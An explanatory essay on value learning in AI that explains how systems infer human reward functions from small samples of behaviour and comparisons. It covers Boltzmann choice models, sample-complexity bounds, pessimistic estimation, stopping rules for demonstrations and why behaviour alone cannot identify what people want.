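# Acting on human values inferred from small samples of behaviour

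## How a machine infers values from what people do

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines can infer what people want from what they do. Engineers use it because goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. People can recognise a good result, but it is not clear how to express one as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. A value-learning system instead estimates the goal by observing people or asking them to choose between options. These observations and choices are usually few, which raises the question of how much evidence, and what kind, would justify an action with serious or irreversible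 consequences.

### Rewards, demonstrations, comparisons and regret

A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or outcome a number for how much the person wants it. In simple cases it is a weighted sum. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug, with one weight each for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the far side, so learning what the person wants means learning three numbers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a route-preference function for Google Maps with 360 million adjustable numbers, which its developers fitted to 110 million trips. Whatever its size, the function a system has learned is a proxy reward. The system cannot directly observe the true reward function, which is the one the person actually has.

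A machine infers values mainly from demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a recorded instance of a person acting, which the system treats as evidence of what the person wants. A comparison is a record of which of two options a person preferred. Jeon and colleagues point out that both are choices from a set of options. In a comparison the person sees both options on a screen, but in a demonstration the options are everything the person could have done. Nobody writes that list down, so the system's designers have to assume one and may get it wrong. Less obvious evidence can also be read as a choice. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on, and a neat row of shoes by the door suggests that somebody thought the tidying worth the effort.

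Regret is how much worse the system's behaviour is than the best possible behaviour, judged by the true reward function. Reward has no natural unit, since multiplying every reward by ten leaves the same behaviour best. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rescale regret so that the best possible behaviour scores 0 and random behaviour scores 1. Suppose the best behaviour is worth 100 points to the person, random behaviour 20, and the system's behaviour 80. The regret is 20 points, which is 0.25 of the 80-point gap between the best behaviour and random behaviour. Because the system doesn't know the true reward function, it can only estimate its regret. It does so by computing how badly its plan would turn out under each reward function that the evidence hasn't ruled out.

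### Two routes from the record to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are records of behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A typical method starts with a guess at the reward function, computes how someone with that reward function would behave, compares the result with the demonstrations, and adjusts the guess. If drivers in the demonstrations cover more motorway miles than predicted, the method increases the weight on motorways. It repeats these steps until the predicted and observed totals agree.

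Ng and Russell recognised from the outset that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A function that scores every outcome at zero fits any behaviour, because it ranks no outcome above another. For some purposes this ambiguity does no harm. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert it observes, judged by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Their guarantee covers only the task the expert demonstrated.

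The other route trains a reward model on comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better. The contractors took an average of three to five seconds per pair and judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, for a total of half an hour to five hours. The reward model, a neural network, learned to predict their choices, and a second network learned behaviour that the reward model scored highly. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

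Developers of language models have since made this approach routine, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer. A reward model is trained on those judgements to score answers, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly.

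### The human model and the meaning of beta

Both routes need a human model, an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. The simplest would have people always pick the best option, but then one slip would rule out the true reward function for good. Most work uses the Boltzmann model instead:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

To turn this into a probability, compute exp(β × value) for every option on the menu and divide each result by the total. Better options are more likely, and clearly better options much more likely, but no option has probability zero. With only two options on the menu and β set to 1, the same formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

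P(first preferred to second) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two options. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁) shows that only the difference between the rewards matters. So, as Liu and colleagues note, such comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. They cannot show whether a person liked both answers or thought both were terrible.

The number β (beta) sets how reliably people choose what is better for them. At β = 0 they choose at random. If one option is worth a point more than the other, they pick it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3, approaching 100% as β grows. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula on the grounds that, among all patterns of choice that come, on average, within a fixed distance of the best, it assumes the least about anything else.

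Researchers disagree about what the randomness represents. Many machine-learning researchers treat it as error by the chooser. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who use the same equation treat it as the effect of things the chooser can see and the observer cannot. The interpretation doesn't change how well the model fits the data, but it considerably changes what a system should do next. A helpful system would correct a commuter's odd detour if it was a mistake, but doing so would be a disservice if the commuter was collecting a child from a friend's house.

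Researchers usually fix β in advance, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard practice as using a single fixed value for the overall noisiness of human feedback. β cannot be estimated from the choices alone, because doubling β and halving every reward gives exactly the same predictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating it requires a calibration reward function that the researchers already know. In the simulations of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), setting β too high damaged the inference more than setting it too low. A high β concentrates probability on a few reward functions, and if the person then makes a poor choice, the likelihood of the true one falls exponentially as β rises. The system ends up confident in the wrong reward function,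 which is worse than being wrong but uncertain when an action is hard to reverse. Christiano and colleagues built in some protection by assuming that their contractors answered at random 10% of the time, since people keep making mistakes even when one option is far better.

### Five evenings

Given a human model, a machine can use Bayes' rule to work out from behaviour how probable each candidate reward function is. Each candidate starts with a prior, its probability before the evidence. The machine multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded behaviour if that candidate were true. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the new probabilities, called the posterior.

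An assistant program that manages someone's calendar and correspondence might have a record of the person choosing work over time with family on five evenings out of five. The program compares two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, the person puts career first and works on 90% of evenings. Under hypothesis B, career and family matter equally to the person, but work comes with deadlines, so they still work on 60% of evenings. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, these rates correspond to valuing an evening of work 2.2 points more than an evening at home under A, and 0.4 points more under B.

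Five working evenings in a row have probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59 under A and 0.6⁵ = 0.078 under B. Their ratio, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.5⁵ = 7.6, because each working evening multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the assistant began with even odds, the odds are now 7.6 to 1, and the posterior probability of A is 7.6/8.6, or 88%.

The posterior probability of A rose quickly, to 60% after one evening at work, 69% after two, then 77%, 84% and 88%. An evening at home would count for more than an evening at work, because it is so unlikely under A (10%, against 40% under B). If the sixth evening were spent with the family, the odds on A would be divided by four and the posterior would fall to about 65%. Whether 88% is enough to act on depends on what the assistant proposes to do.

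### Copying people and going beyond them

An assistant could use the same five evenings without inferring any values. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, fits a rule for choosing actions that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write its objective as the average log-probability of the demonstrated actions, with no reward function. A copying assistant would learn to keep evenings free for work. It would repeat the person's mistakes, and it might behave oddly in a situation unlike any in the record. But it would be acting only on the conclusion that this person works on evenings like these.

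Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function (here, a reward function) that captures what humans care about. The aim is for an AI system pursuing that function to do better for people than they could do for themselves. Imitation can at best match them, as Paul Christiano explains in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, because a more accurate model of a person's behaviour only brings a system closer to perfect mimicry. To do better than the person, the system has to identify which parts of the behaviour were mistakes, so its success depends on its model of mistakes. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

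Only a system that infers a reward function draws large conclusions from the record, because a reward function applies to situations that the record does not contain. An assistant that inferred "career first" from five evenings of behaviour would have a value that bears on whether to accept a job abroad, sell the family house or have another child, whereas a copied habit has no bearing on these decisions.

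Inferred preferences are useful because they can help predict what people would do under conditions they have not faced. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed what those owners would do under other rates. Gillingham and colleagues found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, bring in more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These results depend on the assumption that the inferred preferences hold at tax rates the buyers had not faced.

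*What is ambitious value learning?* treats ambitious value learning as a definition of the behaviour people would want from an AI system. It therefore assumes unlimited computing power and data, even the ability to place people in simulated worlds with false memories to see what they do. This sets aside practical problems, such as a system using its reward function to choose actions before the function has settled, as any real system that acts on a small record of behaviour does.

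### Four gaps between a record and a justified action

The most obvious gap is the small number of observations, and the five evenings may provide less evidence than five separate observations would. The calculation treated each evening as independent evidence. If a single deadline kept the person at work all week, the five evenings are closer to one observation, and the posterior should be closer to 60% than 88%.

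The record may also leave out people whom the decision affects. The assistant observed one person, but a move abroad would uproot a partner and children whose choices it never recorded. Reward models for chatbots have the same problem on a larger scale. Liu and colleagues describe the feedback used to train them as limited, potentially biased and different from one annotator to the next, and the finished system serves people who gave no feedback.

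The sample may also cover too short a time. An accountant who works every evening in the last week of the tax year may spend most of the summer at home. Five evenings from that week could accurately show what the accountant wanted then but be a poor guide to what they will want over the next ten years.

More data of the same kind will not correct a wrong model of human behaviour. Suppose the person's employer checks who is online at night, so that anyone in the job, whatever they care about, works nine evenings in ten. Both hypotheses then predict the record equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the posterior should stay at 50% however long the assistant watches. An assistant that does not know about these checks and keeps its original estimates of 90% and 60% will instead grow more certain with each evening the person works. After ten such evenings, it will put the probability of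 "career first" at 98%.

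## How many observations, and of which situations

The calendar assistant only had to settle whether the person puts career first, and it was close to an answer after five evenings. A realistic reward function involves many such questions, and each needs its own evidence. Statisticians use the term sample complexity for the number of observations needed to bring error below a chosen level with a chosen confidence. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out the sample complexity for reward models that learn from comparisons. They also showed that, however many comparisons the system has, an estimate can be accurate by their measure and still lead to a bad choice.

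### How error falls with the number of comparisons

In their model, a person compares two answers to a prompt and picks one with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives. Each answer has d features, which are numbers describing it, and its reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Developers of language models usually obtain the features by removing the network's last layer and reading off what fed into it. The learner knows the features and has to find the weights. It chooses the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, known as the maximum likelihood estimate. After n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

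error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here δ (delta) is the chance of drawing a sample for which the bound fails, log is the natural logarithm, and C does not depend on n. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

Raising confidence takes far fewer extra comparisons than adding features. With ten features, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 takes 30% more comparisons, whereas going from ten features to twenty takes 77% more. But δ covers only the chance of an unrepresentative sample, not the chance that the model of the human is wrong.

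The constant C grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so strong preferences are the hardest to measure. A person picks an option that is five points better 99.3% of the time and one that is seven points better 99.9% of the time, and it takes many comparisons to tell those rates apart. The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the person picks the better option. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0066 for a gap of five points, so measuring the larger gap to the same precision takes about 38 times as many comparisons. An assistant will learn very quickly that a person would rather miss a dinner than lose a house, but very slowly how strong that preference is. It needs to know the strength to decide how much risk of losing the house is acceptable to avoid missing a dinner.

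Observations are also easy to overcount. A person who ranks nine answers supplies 36 pairs, but in the version of the bound for rankings, n is the number of rankings, so the 36 pairs count as one observation. Records of behaviour can be overcounted too. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) models demonstrations as a single chain in which each situation depends on the one before. Consecutive observations then partly repeat each other, like the five evenings that a single deadline could explain.

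### What the comparisons cover

Zhu and colleagues bound the difference between the estimated weights and the true ones, but they count an error in a feature's weight only to the extent that the compared options differed in that feature. Suppose answers vary in accuracy and politeness, but the two answers in every pair people compared were equally accurate. The bound then holds however wrong the estimated weight on accuracy is. A million more comparisons of this kind would establish how much people value politeness, but not how much they value accuracy.

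Coverage is how well the observed situations and options span those in which the system will act. When options share no features, coverage depends on how the comparisons link them. If people have compared tea with coffee and coffee with juice, the learner can place all three drinks on one scale. If they have also compared two films, but never a film with a drink, more data about drinks or about films won't show how the two groups compare. The assistant has the same problem with a job abroad. It has watched the person choose between working and going home, and neither option is linked to emigrating unless the assistant assumes that the options share features.

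Shared features make small samples useful because they let a choice between one pair of options count as evidence about another pair, but they also allow a single mistake to do lasting damage.

### A thousand comparisons and the wrong meal

Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four abstract options, presented here as meals. A person dislikes fish, which has a weight of −1, and mildly likes lemon, which has a weight of 0.1. The meals are fish with lemon (true reward −0.9), plain fish (−1), plain rice (0) and rice with lemon (0.1). Of the person's n comparisons, one is between plain fish and plain rice, and the other n − 1 are between fish with lemon and plain fish. None includes rice with lemon, the best of the four meals.

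Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks plain rice over plain fish 73% of the time. The other 27% of the time, they pick the fish despite valuing it less, and because no other comparison bears on fish, the maximum likelihood estimate gives it a positive weight. The system then orders fish with lemon, which is worth a full point less to the person than rice with lemon. More data of the same kind cannot correct the mistake, since every later comparison has fish on both sides.

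Their theorem puts the expected loss from acting on the estimate at 0.1 or more for every n above 1, but their proof covers only n above 500. As n grows, the loss settles at about 0.27, which is the 27% chance of the slip multiplied by the one point lost when it happens. The bound on error still keeps shrinking, because it gives almost no weight to a feature that varied in only one of the n comparisons.

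The example is extreme, but the imbalance is realistic. People make everyday choices constantly and major ones only a few times in their lives, so a record of ordinary behaviour will usually contain thousands of observations about the equivalent of lemon and perhaps one about the equivalent of fish.

### The pessimistic estimator

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to choose the option whose lowest plausible reward is highest, instead of the one with the best estimated reward. The pessimistic estimator starts from the same maximum likelihood estimate and uses the error bound to define a region around it that contains every plausible set of weights given the data. In the example, this region is narrow for lemon, which varied in nearly every comparison, and very wide for fish. For each meal, the system finds the lowest reward that any weights in the region would give it, which equals the estimated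 reward minus a penalty. The penalty is larger when the data cover that meal's features less well.

The table shows the calculation for the unlucky case with 1,000 comparisons. The calculation assumes a correct estimate for lemon and, for illustration, a region with a radius of 0.08. Plain rice has no penalty because it is the reference point for the other meals.

| Meal | True reward | Plain estimate | Penalty | Lowest plausible reward |
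|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish with lemon | −0.90 | 1.46 | 2.53 | −1.07 |
| Plain fish | −1.00 | 1.36 | 2.53 | −1.17 |
| Plain rice | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rice with lemon | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The plain estimate favours fish with lemon, and the pessimistic one correctly favours rice with lemon. Nobody compared rice with lemon with anything, but its penalty is small because it differs from plain rice only by the lemon, whose effect was measured 999 times in the fish comparisons. With 4,000 comparisons, the penalty on rice with lemon would halve, but the penalty on fish would stay at 2.53 because there would still be only one comparison between fish and rice. With just 100 comparisons, the penalty on lemon would be about 0.25, and the system would mistakenly choose plain rice, for a loss of 0.1 instead of 1.

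All this assumes that lemon adds as much to rice as it does to fish. If the person likes lemon on fish but hates it on rice, the comparisons cannot show this. The pessimistic estimator will then choose the wrong meal and apply only a small penalty, because the penalty accounts for uncertainty about the weights but not about the choice of features.

The guarantee for the pessimistic estimator requires good coverage of only the best option. If the data cover the best option poorly, the system will still do about as well as any option they cover well. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, given the same coverage, no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They ran their four-option example with between 10 and 500 comparisons, a hundred times at each size. The plain estimate converged by their measure of error but kept producing bad choices, while the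 loss from the pessimistic choices fell towards zero.

The method has two weaknesses when an action is hard to undo. First, it cannot decline to act, so if every option is poorly covered, it takes the one with the least bad guarantee, which may still be terrible. Second, it is hard to apply to the reward models that developers use. Zhu and colleagues note that it may not be possible to run it directly on a neural network, and suggest that the usual practice of keeping a language model close to its original behaviour works as a rough substitute. When reward is not a weighted sum of fixed features, their bound gains a term that does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

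An easier remedy, when a system can choose its comparisons, is to ask about pairs of options that differ in ways the data barely cover. The error bound shows which pairs these are. Asking the person to compare fish with rice eleven times instead of once would reduce the chance that fish wins most of the comparisons from 27% to about 5%, which even a million more questions about lemon could not do.

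### Rare situations

A system that learns by watching behaviour cannot choose which situations it sees and has to wait for each one to arise. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, calculated how long this takes in the simplest case, where a person always does the same thing in the same situation and seeing each situation once is enough. The system observes trajectories, which are complete runs of behaviour, such as one day each. Let S be the number of situations the person ever reaches, and p the chance that a single trajectory includes the rarest of them.

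The chance that N trajectories all miss the rarest situation is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). No other situation is easier to miss, so the chance of missing at least one of the S situations is at most S × e^(−pN). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives the number of trajectories that is sufficient:

N ≥ log(S/δ) / p

With 100 situations and δ = 0.05, log(S/δ) is 7.6. If the rarest situation appears in one trajectory in a hundred, about 760 trajectories are enough, which would take about two years to collect at one a day. If it appears in one in ten thousand, the number rises to about 76,000, which would take about two centuries. The total number of situations matters much less, since doubling it to 200 adds only 9% to the number of trajectories.

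The same reasoning applies to the job abroad. If a person gets such an offer once every ten years on average, an assistant would have to watch for about 30 years to have a 95% chance of seeing how they respond to even one. If the assistant sees no family emergency in five evenings, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that emergencies happen on no more than 45% of evenings.

People do not always act the same way in the same situation, and this enormously raises the number of observations needed. The learner then has to estimate how often the person takes each action in each situation, and Lazzati and Metelli's bound also grows with the inverse square of the error allowed. Suppose there are 100 situations with five possible actions in each, every action has at least a 10% chance of being chosen, and the allowed error in each reward is 0.1. If the rarest situation has a one-in-a-hundred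 chance, the sufficient number rises from 760 trajectories for a person who always acts the same way to about 180 million for one who doesn't. Bounds like this are conservative, and the number actually needed is probably far smaller, but the count still rises in direct proportion to the rarity of the rarest situation.

S and p leave out situations that the person never reaches. Someone who has never been bankrupt, for example, provides no evidence about bankruptcy, and the formula does not account for that gap. The 760 trajectories recover what Lazzati and Metelli call the reward centroid, an average of the reward functions in a certain range that fit the behaviour, rather than the person's true reward function. In recorded situations, the centroid gives a score of 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else. In situations missing from the record, their algorithm gives every action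 the same score, which correctly reflects the lack of evidence.

Zhu and colleagues measure loss as an average over situations, weighted by how often each occurs. A mistake that loses 500 points in a situation with a probability of one in ten thousand adds only 0.05 to that average. A system could therefore pass a strict test of average loss without any evidence about the situations where its mistakes would be worst.

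### Deciding when there is enough

All of these formulas set the number of observations in advance and have to allow for the worst record that might turn up. A system can instead examine the record it has. Trinh and colleagues, whose rescaled regret runs from 0 for the best behaviour to 1 for random behaviour, built a stopping rule on this idea. They say that a robot has reached demonstration sufficiency when, given the demonstrations so far, the probability that its regret is at most ε (epsilon) is at least α (alpha). The user chooses both numbers, for example a regret of 0.3 and a probability of 95%. After each demonstration, the robot goes through the following steps:

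1. It draws a large number of reward functions at random from the posterior, so that more probable ones come up more often.
2. It works out the behaviour that is best under the single most probable reward function. This is its plan.
3. It computes the regret of that plan under each of the reward functions it drew.
4. It sorts these regrets from lowest to highest and reads off the value 95% of the way up, a figure known as the value-at-risk.
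5. If the value-at-risk is no higher than ε, it stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

Because the draws are a sample, Trinh and colleagues take a value slightly further up the list to be safe. With 1,000 draws, they would use roughly the 961st value instead of the 950th.

Suppose the assistant applies the rule to decide whether to turn down all the family's evening invitations for a year. Turning them down would have a regret of 0 if the person puts career first and 0.9 if career and family matter equally. After the five working evenings, the probability that they matter equally is still 12%, so the value-at-risk at the 95% level is 0.9 and the assistant has to keep watching. After eight working evenings in a row, that probability falls to 3.8%, the value-at-risk drops to 0, and the assistant can go ahead. At the 99% level, it would need twelve such evenings.

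Once the probability of the second hypothesis falls below 5%, its regret no longer affects the result, so the rule would give the same answer even if turning down the invitations ended the marriage. Value-at-risk limits how often the plan goes badly but not how badly, so it is a poor safeguard on its own for actions that cannot be undone.

In simple tests, the rule needed very little data. Trinh and colleagues tried it on five-by-five grids with four kinds of cell, so the robot had four weights to learn. Each demonstration showed the best move from one randomly chosen cell. The value-at-risk was high after one or two demonstrations, as it should be, and close to zero after five or six. In almost every grid, the true regret was below the limit the robot had estimated.

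Earlier guarantees needed far more demonstrations. For the same kind of problem, Abbeel and Ng's 2004 bound requires 1,624,056 to guarantee a regret of 0.1, and a quarter as many, 406,014, for a regret of 0.2. Much of the reduction since then comes from assumptions. The posterior already contains a human model with a fixed β, and a handful of demonstrations is enough only if that model is about right, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound does not depend on how the expert makes mistakes.

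Trinh and colleagues also compared their rule with simpler ones, including one that stops when the robot's plan has not changed for several demonstrations in a row. That rule was much less accurate at identifying when the robot had learned enough, since a plan can stay the same just because successive demonstrations repeat the same information.

Mistakes in the demonstrations did moderate harm. The most dangerous error is to declare the demonstrations sufficient when they are not. The rate of this error stayed below 5% until around 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, then kept rising. When the robot could choose where to ask for its next demonstration, it asked where its plan had the highest value-at-risk, which reduced the share of cells in which it needed demonstrations by about 13%.

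Eleven people from a university campus then taught the robot in a grid world and a simple driving simulation. With the new rule they had to demonstrate 22% of the situations in the grid world, compared with 45% and 64% under two simpler rules. In the driving simulation the figures were 25%, 69% and 60%. Participants rated the behaviour learned under the new rule slightly higher, but the differences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people. The study therefore supports the claim that the rule saves effort, but provides little evidence about whether people were happier with the result.

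The participants also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people picked informative examples, while the simulation picked cells at random. If so, the low numbers depend on the person trying to teach. A program that observes someone's ordinary evening may need a much longer record, because that person isn't choosing actions to inform it.

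The rule also assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, that the robot and the person share those features, and that the robot can work out the best behaviour for any reward function it draws. Trinh and colleagues call these assumptions strong but common in their field. They are easy to satisfy in a grid with four kinds of cell, but nobody has a list of the features that matter in deciding where a family should live. A stopping rule that leaves out a feature can give high confidence that regret is low when it is not.

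### Faster rates and what they assume

Theorists have since improved on the older estimates of how many demonstrations are needed. Zhu and colleagues' bound for one common form of inverse reinforcement learning grows with the number of courses of action open to the person, which exceeds a million for ten steps with four choices at each. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a bound that does not depend on that number. They measure how far the learned behaviour is from the expert's by KL divergence, which is zero when both give the same probability to every course of events and grows as those probabilities differ more. The part of this divergence that comes from having too little data falls as 1/n, whereas earlier analyses had errors falling as 1/√n. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes ten times the data instead of a hundred.

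The improvement is smaller for the reward function itself. The squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, so the error falls as 1/√n, as it does for comparisons. Halving the error in a system's estimate of what a person wants therefore still takes four times the data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that no method can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors, at least when actions have predictable results and the expert fits the model.

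The result assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features and that a change in any of the weights would change the person's behaviour. An earlier result on recovering the weights required the person to visit every situation at some minimum rate, but this one does not. Coverage still matters, because if a weight has only a slight effect on behaviour in the recorded setting, the constant in the bound and the number of demonstrations needed before the bound applies can both become very large. When no reward function of the assumed form fits the person, the method converges on the closest fit, and more data only narrows the estimate around that fit.

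Letting the system give more than one answer can also reduce the number of demonstrations it needs. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, consider a system that learns from an imperfect demonstrator and then offers k answers, of which only the best counts towards its score. To come within ε of the demonstrator's performance, the system needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations if it gives one answer, and on the order of 1/ε if it gives two or more.

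They explain the difference with a case in which one of two answers is right and the demonstrator gives the right one slightly more than half the time (52% at ε = 0.01). A system that has to commit to one answer needs on the order of 10,000 demonstrations to work out which is more common. A system that may offer both only has to make sure that the right answer is among those it offers, and for problems of that kind, on the order of 100 demonstrations are enough.

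Chakraborty and Ma assume that the system starts with a finite list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. They also assume that something reliably picks the best answer, and do not analyse what happens when the choice is imperfect. An assistant can come close to meeting the second assumption by drafting two replies to an invitation and letting the person choose which to send. For a decision like whether to sell the family house, it has to commit to one answer, so it needs the larger number of demonstrations.

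## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Collecting more demonstrations reduces only sampling error, which arises when a small sample happens to be unusual. Two other kinds of error do not shrink as the record grows. First, different reward functions can predict exactly the same behaviour, in which case no amount of it will show which one the person has. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Second, the human model can be wrong, as it was for the assistant that knew nothing of the employer's night-time checks.

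### Two reasons to make coffee

Suppose a person grinds beans every morning, makes coffee and drinks it. Two reward functions could explain this:

| Action | Likes the coffee | Likes the grinding |
|---|---|---|
| Grind the beans and make coffee | −1 | 2 |
| Drink the coffee | 3 | 0 |
| Pour the coffee away | 0 | −3 |
| Skip coffee | 0 | 0 |

Under both functions, making and drinking the coffee is worth 2 points in total and skipping it is worth 0. Once the coffee is ready, drinking it is 3 points better than pouring it away. The Boltzmann model therefore predicts the same choices, and the same mistakes, for both. The difference matters when the assistant considers buying a machine that makes coffee at the press of a button. Using the machine raises the value of a morning from 2 points to 3 for someone who likes the coffee, but lowers it to 0 for someone who likes the grinding.

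Every reward function r has endless doubles of this kind:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the situation that follows, and E is the average over what might follow. The discount rate γ (gamma) is the share of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. Φ (phi) can assign any number to each situation. In the coffee example, γ is 1, and Φ is 3 when coffee is ready and 0 otherwise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that, for people who follow a forward-looking version of the Boltzmann model, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when this formula turns one into the other. The system cannot tell such reward functions apart from behaviour, however rich the data, even if it knows γ and the consequences of every action.

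A real system has no direct access to γ, or to what the person believes about the consequences of an action. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour alone does not identify these either. Someone who carries an umbrella on a clear day may hate getting wet or may have misread the forecast. Researchers can sometimes recover beliefs if they already know the reward function, for example by assuming that a serving player wants only to win the game.

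The coffee ambiguity does no harm as long as the kitchen stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that, under the Boltzmann model, little ambiguity remains if the system uses the reward function only in the environment where it was learned. More varied observation also helps, since a few mornings in an office with both a grinder and a machine could settle a question that another thousand in the same kitchen could not.

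People who are still learning a task reveal even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a case where the system knows only that a learner's average regret falls towards zero. The system can infer the learner's preferred action in each situation but nothing general about the rest of their preferences. The second-best option could be almost as good as the best or disastrous, and the system would need to know which if the best were unavailable.

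### Any behaviour fits any reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a worse ambiguity. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. She matches his bet instead of folding. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, and have judged from his confident play that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to match the bet.

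Their theorem generalises the example. A planner is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's skill, bias and error. A human model is a guess at the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann remove sampling error by supposing that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation. The system then has to split this behaviour into a planner and a reward function. For someone who often works in the evening, the possible pairs include these:

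| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what they do each evening | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what they do each evening | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By fixed habit, whatever they want |
| Both a career and a family life | Sensibly, but underestimating how long work takes |

All four predict the same evenings. Any reward function can explain any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. Observing the person in new places helped with the coffee but does not help here, because the system can already predict what the person will do in those places.

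Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how harmful this ignorance could be. Whatever a system does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. If the worst possible mistake would lose 100 points, any plan could lose 50 or more.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between hypotheses that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) criticises the usual statements of this principle for leaving "simplicity" undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann define it as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and find that preferring the simplest pair still doesn't identify the true one.

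They argue that no pair of planner and reward function can be much simpler than the behaviour it produces, because a program for the pair becomes a program for the behaviour with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. A program for the behaviour also needs only a few more lines to become any one of the first three pairs in the table. For the first pair, those lines give 1 point to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and then choose the action with the most points. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be. Turning any pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one for the reward function and one for the planner, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the reverse.

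The sensible pair is probably longer because it has to specify every bias and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This effect, called anchoring, seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would need a number for each. A simplicity prior usually halves the starting probability for each extra bit of program, so a sensible pair that is 20 bits longer than a senseless one starts out about a million times less likely. Because both pairs predict the same behaviour, observing more of it doesn't change that ratio.

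The results on the senseless and opposite pairs hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples to support their claim that the sensible pair is longer, but it remains a conjecture. Even without it, the result about opposites would leave a system unable to tell helping from harming.

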